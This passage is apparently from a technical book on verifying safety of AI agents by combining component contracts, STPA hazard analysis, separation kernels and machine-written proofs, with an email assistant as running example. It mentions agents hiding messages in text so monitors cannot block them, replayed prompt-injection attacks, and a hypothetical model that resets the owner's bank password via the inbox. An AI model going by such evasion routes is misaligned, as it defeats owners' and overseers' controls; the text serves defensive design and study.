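An engineer also has to make sure that running one component doesn't change the conditions under which another was verified. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) builds this requirement into a system for agents that make purchases and bookings. The agent must attach to every tool call a proof that the call respects agreed limits, such as a budget. A fixed program checks the proof before running the call. The tools come in reusable modules, and each module's description includes what can happen while the module is idle.

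Idle periods matter because outside events continue during them. Suppose a trip has a budget of €2,000. The payment module has authorised charges of up to €1,500, and merchants have collected €1,200 so far. If the booking module counted only the money already collected, it would allow a hotel costing €700. A merchant could then collect the remaining €300 while the booking was under way, bringing the total to €2,200. In Ciliberto and colleagues' example, commitments count against the budget instead, and the payment module records each instruction before sending it. The full €1,500 therefore counts from the start, and the system refuses the hotel.

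Ciliberto and colleagues prove that guarantees established separately for each module still hold in the combined system if, while any tool runs, the other modules change only in ways their idle descriptions allow. An engineer can then combine payment and booking without a new proof about how each module works. Someone still has to show that the real bank and hotel services meet this condition, and that the agreed limits prevent the harms the parties care about.

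### Contracts for language-model agents

The guarantees in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* hold even for a hostile agent, because the contracts describe the tools and the system isolates the agent from everything else. Writing a contract for the model itself is much harder. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, published two months earlier, lists contracts for agents with unpredictable outputs as an open challenge. It also reports that no study had provided a general method for verifying a multi-agent system from its parts.

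Xiao and colleagues take an intermediate approach by writing contracts for an agent's tool calls and enforcing them with a separate program. They tested it on seven kinds of customer-service work, with 40 tasks of each kind. The written procedure allowed some of the tasks but not others.

| Setup | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
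| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, putting the procedure in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while the contracts still blocked 98%. The team built the contracts from the benchmark's own procedures, so the result measures how well the program enforces rules that someone has already stated clearly. When the team replayed recorded AgentDojo attacks from 22 models, the contracts would have reduced the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Most of the attacks that got through involved no malicious tool call.

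An attacker may try to break a contract's assumption, because the guarantee then no longer applies. Xiao and colleagues' program reports broken assumptions separately from broken guarantees. It can also withhold a tool result that violates an assumption, but it cannot undo what the tool has already done.

The program looks for conflicts between contracts by testing whether any run could satisfy all of them at once. It would find a conflict if one contract required a daily summary by email and another banned all outgoing mail. But if the first contract instead required an emailed receipt for every payment, the program would miss the conflict, because a run with no payments satisfies both. The owner would discover it when they tried to pay a bill. Xiao and colleagues call their work a first step towards combining agent contracts, and they do not prove that two agents' contracts are compatible.

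Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose contracts that hold with a known probability. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms. One layer checks that the robot's plan fits the instructions and policies, another that conditions in the building are ones the robot is certified for, and another that its movements are safe. Each layer's guarantee provides the next layer's assumption. If the guarantees are G₁, G₂ and G₃, the chance that all three hold is

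P(G₁) × P(G₂ given G₁) × P(G₃ given G₁ and G₂)

If each factor is 0.99, the product is about 0.9703. If engineers know only that each guarantee holds 99% of the time overall, the chance that all three hold is still at least 1 − 0.03, or 0.97. Overlapping failures matter much less here than for redundant monitors, because the chain needs every layer to work. But the bound applies only under conditions like those in which the probabilities were measured, and an attacker will try to create different conditions. The paper is a proposal, and it lists as open problems how to estimate the probabilities, cope with changes in use and extend the method to several agents.

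### Leveson's systems view

All these methods depend on someone writing the right contracts. Nancy Leveson, who with John Knight ran the experiment on separately written programs, has long argued that safety belongs to a whole system and not to its components. Her chapter *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), treats safety as an emergent property, meaning one that arises from how the parts interact. Engineers can therefore build a dangerous system entirely from reliable components. For example, a valve that always opens on command is reliable, but whether opening it is safe depends on what is in the pipe.

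*Safe Composition of Real Time Software*, by Bate and Conmy, describes a problem of this kind on the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, which began to restart itself repeatedly in 1997, a few days into its mission. A low-priority task was using a resource that a high-priority task needed. Medium-priority tasks kept interrupting the low-priority one, so it did not release the resource. Another high-priority task detected that the waiting task had not finished and reset the system. The operating system worked as its makers intended, but one of its default settings was wrong for this spacecraft.

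The email assistant could leak private mail in a similar way. Suppose the owner asks it to move a meeting, and the assistant copies part of a private letter into the calendar entry's notes to explain why. The tracker labels the notes correctly. The permission check allows the call because it doesn't count editing the owner's calendar as sending a message. The calendar service then emails the updated entry, including the notes, to all the guests, as it does after every change. Every component has met its specification, but the designer treated the calendar only as storage and overlooked that it also sends data.

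Leveson finds the hardest problems at such interfaces, including those between machines and people. She attributes most accidents and incidents with highly automated aircraft to how the aircraft, its electronics and its cockpit displays fit together, and to what this demands of the pilots, although reports have blamed them on human error. A safe design can also become unsafe when a change in the system or its surroundings breaks an assumption behind the original analysis. For example, the calendar service might have started emailing its notes only after an update.

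Leveson's method for finding these hazards is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They draw the system as a set of controllers, including people, with the commands each gives and the feedback it receives. They then consider four ways each command could be unsafe. The results for the command to pay an electricity bill might include the following.

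| What goes wrong with the command | Possible harm |
|---|---|
| The assistant does not give it | The supplier cuts off the electricity |
| The assistant gives it when it should not | The money goes to a forger |
| The assistant gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The payment leaves before the owner's salary arrives, and the bank charges a fee |
| The assistant stops too soon or continues too long | Monthly payments continue after the owner moves house |

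Finally, the analysts look for causes, which often include a controller having wrong information. For example, if the bank's reply gets lost, the assistant may still list the bill as unpaid and request a second payment. An engineer who examined only the permission check might never consider an unpaid bill or a lost reply, because neither involves a fault in the check.

### Assigning constraints to components

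Leveson's own process partly addresses the objection to separate components. Engineers first set requirements and constraints for the whole system. They then divide it into subsystems, design the interfaces, and refine the constraints until they can assign them to individual subsystems. By the end, the design should be detailed enough for teams to build the subsystems independently.

To prevent the calendar leak, the whole system must keep private text from reaching outsiders. The designer could assign part of this constraint to the calendar service by requiring it to leave notes out of its emails. If the service's supplier will not guarantee this, the designer can require the permission check to treat every calendar change as a message to all the guests. An engineer can verify either requirement in one component. Safety requirements can therefore still be separated under the systems view,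 but someone must study the whole system before deciding what each component must guarantee.

Bate and Conmy tried to do as much of this work as possible one component at a time. They analysed a small operating system by considering what would happen if its services acted when they should not, failed to act, acted early or late, or gave a wrong value. At first they examined each of its calls in isolation, but learned little because they could not see what caused a failure or what it would affect. They learned more by considering the situations in which programs use the calls. For a component of this size, the method usually produces 20 to 30 requirements, which the engineers turn into contracts with the application. Some of these requirements conflict. One required the system to disable interrupts, the signals that let urgent events pause a running task, and another required it to enforce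 them. The engineers could choose between the two only when they knew what the application needed.

Advocates of contracts and of the systems view can agree on all this and still disagree about how much an engineer can learn from studying a component alone. A proof that combines contracts covers only the interactions that someone has described, and no theorem shows that a list of assumptions is complete. STPA does not prove completeness either, because its results depend on which commands and situations the analysts think of. Its advantage is that analysts must look for interactions before they settle on the components' contracts.

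Some hazards may have no suitable component to constrain. If two agents can hide messages in ordinary text, a monitor cannot reliably block the hidden messages while allowing the rest. The designer can still impose a stricter limit, such as letting the agents exchange only dates and amounts from a fixed list, but then the agents could not negotiate anything outside that list.

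## Whether separation makes verification easier

An engineer who has contracts for five components can check each component against its contract and then check that the contracts fit together. The usual argument for this, instead of checking the whole assistant at once, is based on counting states. A component's state is everything it currently stores, such as the list of confirmations that a permission check has not yet used.

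### The number of states to examine

Suppose each of the five components can be in 1,000 states. If every combination is possible, the assistant has 1,000⁵ = 10¹⁵ joint states. A computer that examined a million states a second would need about 32 years to examine them all. Checking the components one at a time requires examining only 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 states, which would take the same computer 0.005 seconds.

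Checking the interfaces adds to this work. A very cautious engineer might check every combination of states for every pair of components. Five components form ten pairs, with 1,000² combinations each, so this adds 10 million combinations, which take ten seconds to check.

The whole assistant is easier to check than the number of joint states suggests, because many of those states can never occur and a proof can cover many states in one step, as Ammann's induction did for the traffic lights. The saving from separation can also disappear if all five components write to one shared memory, because any of them may change the data another is using, and an engineer then cannot examine any of them alone. Noninterference compares two runs, so a direct check of the whole assistant would have to examine pairs of joint states, of which there are up to 10³⁰.

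For an AI agent, the main obstacle is the size of one component. Suppose one of the five is a language model that reads a history of 100,000 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 10 to the power 500,000 possible histories, so the other four components' 4,000 states make no difference to the total. Separation doesn't make it easier to verify a requirement that depends on what the model does with those histories. It helps only where the engineer can leave the model out of the verification by assuming that it may request any call at any time. The approval requirement still holds under that assumption, but the ban on dangerous help does not.

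### What to recheck after replacing the model

When the designer replaces a part, an engineer has to recheck every requirement with an X in that part's column of the design matrix. The email assistant has six requirements, including that the owner's tasks get done.

| Part replaced | Requirements to recheck |
|---|---|
| The model, when the assistant relies on it alone | All 6 |
| The model, in the design with separate components | 2: dangerous requests, the owner's tasks |
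| Permission check | 4: approval, private mail, strangers' text, the owner's tasks |
| Either label | 2: the label's own requirement, the owner's tasks |
| Learned monitor | 2: dangerous requests, the owner's tasks |
| Stop switch | 1: stopping |

After a change of model, two requirements need rechecking, and only one of them is a safety requirement. Changing the permission check takes more work, but the designer decides when to do it, whereas the supplier may change the model without asking. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists such updates among the reasons traditional ways of arguing that a system is safe do not work well for AI.

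The engineer might hope to reuse the old model's test results. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, discuss a way to judge what such evidence is worth. Let c be the claim, e the evidence and ¬c the opposite of the claim. One popular measure of the evidence's weight is

(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c))

Suppose a model passes a test that a safe model would pass 90% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time. The weight of that result is (0.9 − 0.3)/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. But if the old model took the test, its result may be equally likely whether the new model is safe or not, in which case the weight is zero. In practice, two models from one supplier are probably similar enough that the old model's result is some evidence about the new one, but nobody knows how much. A proof about the permission check still applies in full, because the check has not changed.

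### How far testing can go

Testing is the only method available for the requirements that depend on the model, and it needs a lot of trials. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs this chance to be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

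For p = 1 in 10,000, this gives 29,956 trials, hence the figure of about 30,000 for testing two monitors together. If one failure occurs during testing, the number rises to about 47,000. At one minute each, 30,000 trials take three weeks on one machine, which is feasible. Testing for a rate of 1 in 10 million would take 57 years of machine time.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that the system stays the same. Rewording 300 requests to make 30,000 may add little information. An attacker's requests will not resemble the test requests, and replacing the model changes the system.

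For learned components, the failure rate is often a bigger obstacle than the number of trials. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) compare typical image and data classifiers with the strictest level in industrial safety standards, which allows failure on between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 demands. The classifiers got between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 cases wrong, even after developers had applied many of the usual remedies. A component that fails once in 1,000 trials would fail about 30 times in the test above. The classifier figures are from 2022, but the miss rate of Anthropic's best probe falls in the same range.

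Ordinary software has faults too, roughly in proportion to its length. microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, a blog post by a leader of an operating-system project, gives a rule of thumb of 1 to 5 faults per 1,000 lines. At that rate, a 100-line permission check would have roughly a 10% to 50% chance of containing a fault, while a 100,000-line program would have 100 to 500 faults. A software fault recurs whenever the same events do, so an attacker who finds one can trigger it at will. This is a reason to keep the check short and prove it correct instead of relying on tests.

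### Separation kernels

Even a perfect permission check is useless if another program on the same computer can alter it. The engineer therefore also has to verify the mechanism that keeps the components apart.

In *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, Rushby (1981) argued that security kernels of the time did too much. They enforced one policy across the whole computer, but ordinary jobs kept needing exceptions. For example, a program that printed files at every level of secrecy could not delete them without breaking the kernel's rules. Designers therefore gave such programs special privileges, and engineers had to verify all of them along with the kernel. One system passed messages between a secret network and a less secret one, with an officer checking everything that left the secret side. Its kernel forbade sending messages from the secret network to the less secret one, so the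 designers added privileged programs to bypass the rule. Verifying those programs took far more resources than planned.

Rushby proposed designing the system as if each component had its own computer, with a few wires between them. His example is a device that encrypts a computer's messages before they reach a network. A "red" component handles the unencrypted messages, a "black" one handles the network, and an encryption unit sits between them. Red and black must also exchange some unencrypted information, such as addresses, so a second wire bypasses the encryption. The red software is too large to verify and might send private text down that wire. Rushby therefore puts a small program called a censor on the wire, which lets through only traffic that looks like legitimate addressing. The email assistant has much the same structure, with the model in place of the red software and the permission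 check in place of the censor. The censor does not stop every leak either, but it reduces how much someone could leak to an acceptable level.

A separation kernel lets all these components share one processor while behaving as if they were on separate machines. It does not enforce any policy. Suppose the processor carries out an operation for the red component, taking the machine from state X to state Y. Let RED(X) be the part of the state that the red component can see, and BLACK(X) the part that the black one can see. The kernel must guarantee that

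RED(Y) = the result of red's own operation on RED(X)

BLACK(Y) = BLACK(X)

The red component then gets the same results as it would on a private machine, with no effect visible to the black one. Four more conditions cover devices such as disks and network cards. To account for the permitted wires, the engineer imagines cutting them by giving each end its own copy of whatever the two components share. If this leaves the components completely isolated, those wires were their only connections.

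Separation lets an engineer verify the kernel without knowing the policy, and verify the censor as though it ran on its own machine. Rushby describes a working kernel that took up about 5,000 words of memory, including its data. Its designers kept it small partly by giving each component a fixed area of memory, letting each run until it yielded the processor, and barring devices from writing directly to memory. The paper explains the method of proof but does not report a finished proof of that kernel.

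### seL4 and a helicopter

The best-known verified kernel is seL4, a microkernel, meaning it contains only the parts of an operating system that need full control of the machine. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), it has 8,700 lines of C code, and verifying it took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years. That is 23 lines of proof for each line of code, and about 435 lines of code per person-year. Linux and Windows have tens of millions of lines. At seL4's rate, verifying 10 million lines would take about 23,000 person-years. The actual figure would probably be higher, because parts of a large program interact.

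The original proof showed that the C code behaves as a mathematical specification requires. Later work showed that the specification provides certain security properties, and that the compiled program on some processors matches the C code, so on those processors the guarantee no longer depends on the compiler. It still depends on the hardware working as documented, which microkerneldude considers doubtful for real chips. The guarantee applies only to particular versions of the kernel, and a change that looks trivial can invalidate it. It also does not rule out timing leaks, in which one program learns a secret from how long another takes, because the standard descriptions of processors leave out time.

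DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for much of the later verification and for trials on real machines. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme put seL4 on the mission computer of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Some of the other software, including a copy of Linux, remained unverified and ran in its own compartment. The programme gave a team of professional attackers full control of that compartment, but they could not break out of it or disrupt the helicopter's operation.

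A failed attack is weaker evidence than a proof, since a better team might have succeeded. But the trial shows that engineers can protect a large system without verifying most of it. The kernel only keeps components apart, though. It could keep a language model away from the bank password, but it would protect a permission check even if the check's rules were wrong.

### Proofs written by machines

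When verifying a kernel took 20 person-years, engineers could practically verify only small components. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported a project with the company Theorem that reduced the labor required. In a few weeks, Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

The proofs started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Anthropic turned each test's expected outcome into a mathematical statement, Claude wrote a proof, and a proof checker called Rocq accepted or rejected it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 small test programs built from the libraries. They show that each program finishes normally on any input under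 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They assume that the program does one thing at a time and has a fixed amount of memory, and that it runs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The libraries may still have other bugs.

The Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof, 900 times as many as for seL4. It also reports that Claude found hundreds of faults that the fuzz tests had missed. The comparison with seL4 makes the AI's work look more impressive than it is, because proving that a program never crashes is a weaker result than proving that it always does the right thing.

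Three weeks later, Google DeepMind published a more ambitious result. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the software behind the Signal messaging protocol, down to its machine code. One of the properties is that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof relies on about 26,000 lines that a person has to trust, which define the properties and describe how the processor works.

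Nobody needs to read the 6.5 million lines. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is an ideal job for language models because a small, verified checker rejects every invalid proof, so it does not matter if a model writes nonsense. If that is right, the length of a component matters much less than it did, and an engineer could verify a large permission system instead of designing a tiny one.

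However, the checker can't verify that a proof covers the right requirement. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier method in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. The checker accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of coding problems. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the program should achieve, so the checker had verified only lesser properties, such as that the program finishes. Only 1.9% referred to a definition in the separate specification. The main cause was the method's example prompt, which didn't state what the program should achieve. A program can also state its goal meaningfully without referring to the specification.

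Vempaty and colleagues' system forces every program to refer to its specification, but 11.5% of the verified programs in one test and 14.8% in another still failed hidden tests. They illustrate the problem with a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer is not negative, a program that always returns 0 passes. The email assistant's payment rule could fail in the same way. If the specification required every payment to have a matching entry in the record of confirmations, a program could satisfy it by writing the entry itself just before paying.

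Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the hard part is now writing specifications and choosing the right model and assumptions. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but Vempaty and colleagues' results support their conclusion. Anthropic's project avoided much of this difficulty because "does not crash" means nearly the same thing for every program, and somebody had already written the tests. The owner's approval is harder to specify because no fuzz test defines what counts as approval.

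AI can also help with specifications, up to a point. In *Fighting AI with AI*, Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025) propose that a language model list the possible readings of an English requirement and that a person choose between them by looking at concrete cases. For example, "No payment without approval" might mean that the owner has approved the payee, the payee and the amount, or this one payment. An engineer could ask the owner whether the assistant may pay a plumber $80 twice after a single confirmation, and if the owner says no, only the last reading remains.

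If proofs are easy to produce, there is less reason to keep a component's code small and more reason to keep its specification short. A person still has to read the specification and decide whether it describes what the owner wants, which is much easier for a component that does one thing. There is also still reason to keep requirements out of the model. A machine could probably prove that the software running a language model never crashes, but it cannot prove that the model never helps a poisoner, because nobody can state that requirement precisely enough.

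### What researchers have proved about AI agents

So far, proofs about agents cover the programs around the model. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a program that decides whether to allow each tool call, with a proof that its decisions exactly match the policy's formal meaning. In a customer-service benchmark, agents without the program made at least 33 calls that the policy forbade, and agents with it made none. The share of tasks completed did not change significantly when the agents received feedback about blocked calls. The program can also look for a similar call that the policy allows and return it with a proof.

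Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, studied how changing an agent's permissions can have unexpected effects. For example, widening a permission can block a legitimate payment and allow a forbidden one. Suppose the email assistant has permission for one payment to an electrician and, next on the list, one payment to a plumber. It can pay the plumber and then the electrician. If the owner widens the first permission to cover either of them, paying the plumber uses up that permission, and the assistant can no longer pay the electrician. It can, however, pay the plumber a second time, which the original permissions didn't allow.

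Shivakumar and colleagues proved conditions under which a change keeps every declared job working. In a test with 51 changes, their method certified all 21 that kept every job working and none of the 30 that broke one. A certified change can still be unsafe. For example, raising the number of times a confidential report can be emailed from one to two breaks no declared job, but it allows the report to be sent a second time.

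*Tether* deals with agents that run whole scripts, whose effects an ordinary check cannot determine in advance. It first runs each action in a disposable sandbox and lets it go ahead only if the policy allows the effects observed there. With one policy for all tasks, it blocked every attack of the kinds it was designed to stop, while blocking fewer than 5% of harmless actions.

The table compares these proofs with the one for FIDES, Microsoft's label tracker.

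| System | What the proof establishes | What the guarantee still relies on |
|---|---|---|
| *LEANGUARD* | The program admits exactly the calls that the formal policy allows | A formal policy that matches the company's real rules |
| Agenra | A certified change to permissions keeps every declared job working | One call at a time, the same results from outside services, and unverified Python code |
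| *Tether* | The policy never allows certain sequences, such as using the network after reading a sensitive file | A true picture of each action from what it does in the sandbox |
| FIDES | Secret data does not reach outsiders while the sequence of calls stays the same | Correct first labels and tools that work as described |

None of the proofs shows that the policy fits the real requirement. Shivakumar and colleagues give an example in which an agent must send the public part of a private report to one person. A policy that checks only for public data and the right recipient would also let the agent send that person an unrelated public document, even though the program would enforce the policy perfectly. Allegrini and colleagues' temporal-logic statements can help a designer notice missing rules, but they don't prove anything about a finished product.

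The labels first assigned to data also remain unverified. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which replayed recorded attacks through formal monitors, calls reliable records of where data came from a prerequisite for any rule that depends on earlier steps. Agenra lets a designer declare that a tool removes the private parts of a report, and labels the tool's output public. If the tool misses a private paragraph, the label is wrong and every later check accepts it. Similarly, if an attacker has altered an address book, a program that correctly follows a rule to use that book will use a wrong address.

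The trusted base also includes people and connecting code. Agenra can prove that someone approved a call and that the agent has not used the approval before, but not that the approval was sensible. The verified core receives each call through ordinary Python code, which could pass on the wrong call.

The model remains unverified in all these systems. That is acceptable where the proof holds whatever the model requests, but some systems also use a model for part of the checking. *Lean4Agent* (2026) describes an agent's workflow in the same formal language as several of these proofs, then uses a language model to help judge whether each step met its conditions. The result for those conditions is therefore only as reliable as the model's judgment.

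### From components to a claim about the whole

A manufacturer who wants to show that the email assistant is safe has to combine a proof about one component, test results for another and a supplier's promise about a third. Engineers in the nuclear and aviation industries do this with a safety case, a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In a safety case, evidence supports smaller claims, which together support the main claim.

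For the approval requirement, the main claim might be that no payment leaves without the owner's approval. Four smaller claims could support it:

- The permission check releases a payment only if it matches an unused confirmation. The evidence is a proof.
- Only the check can use the bank password. The evidence is an inspection of how the system stores it.
- The phone shows the true payee and amount. The evidence is testing.
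- The owner reads the screen before confirming. The evidence is a study of real users, and it may be poor.

Adler and Klaes describe how suppliers can write such arguments for their own components. The manufacturer then joins these arguments like contracts. The arguments rest on some assumptions that no other component can guarantee. For example, if a machine detects workers with an infrared camera, someone has to make sure that the workers' clothes do not hide their body heat. Another such assumption is that the owner pays attention to the screen.

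Even if all four claims are true, the main claim does not follow without a fifth, that there is no other way for a payment to leave without approval. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a side condition, and want engineers to state it and support it with evidence like any other claim. Whenever an argument considers a list of components or hazards one by one, its author has to show that the list is complete.

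This is the weakest step for AI. In a traditional system, the designers specify what each part can do, so they can check the design for other routes. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover what an AI model can do only after training it, and sometimes only after releasing it. Suppose the assistant can read mail and open web links. A new model could go to the bank's website, ask to reset the password, find the reset link in the owner's inbox and log in. The route existed all along, but the old model never found it. The old safety case is therefore wrong, even though every component still meets its contract.

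The manufacturer could close that route by keeping the bank's emails away from the model, and could look for others by assuming that the model is as capable and hostile as any human attacker. This argument would still hold if the model were replaced, as long as the search for routes was thorough. There is no equivalent argument for the ban on dangerous help. The only evidence is test results for one version of the model and one version of the monitor, so the safety case can support only a claim about how often that pair fails on requests like those in the test. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest marking this kind of gap with an explicit claim that has no supporting evidence, so that readers of the case cannot overlook it.
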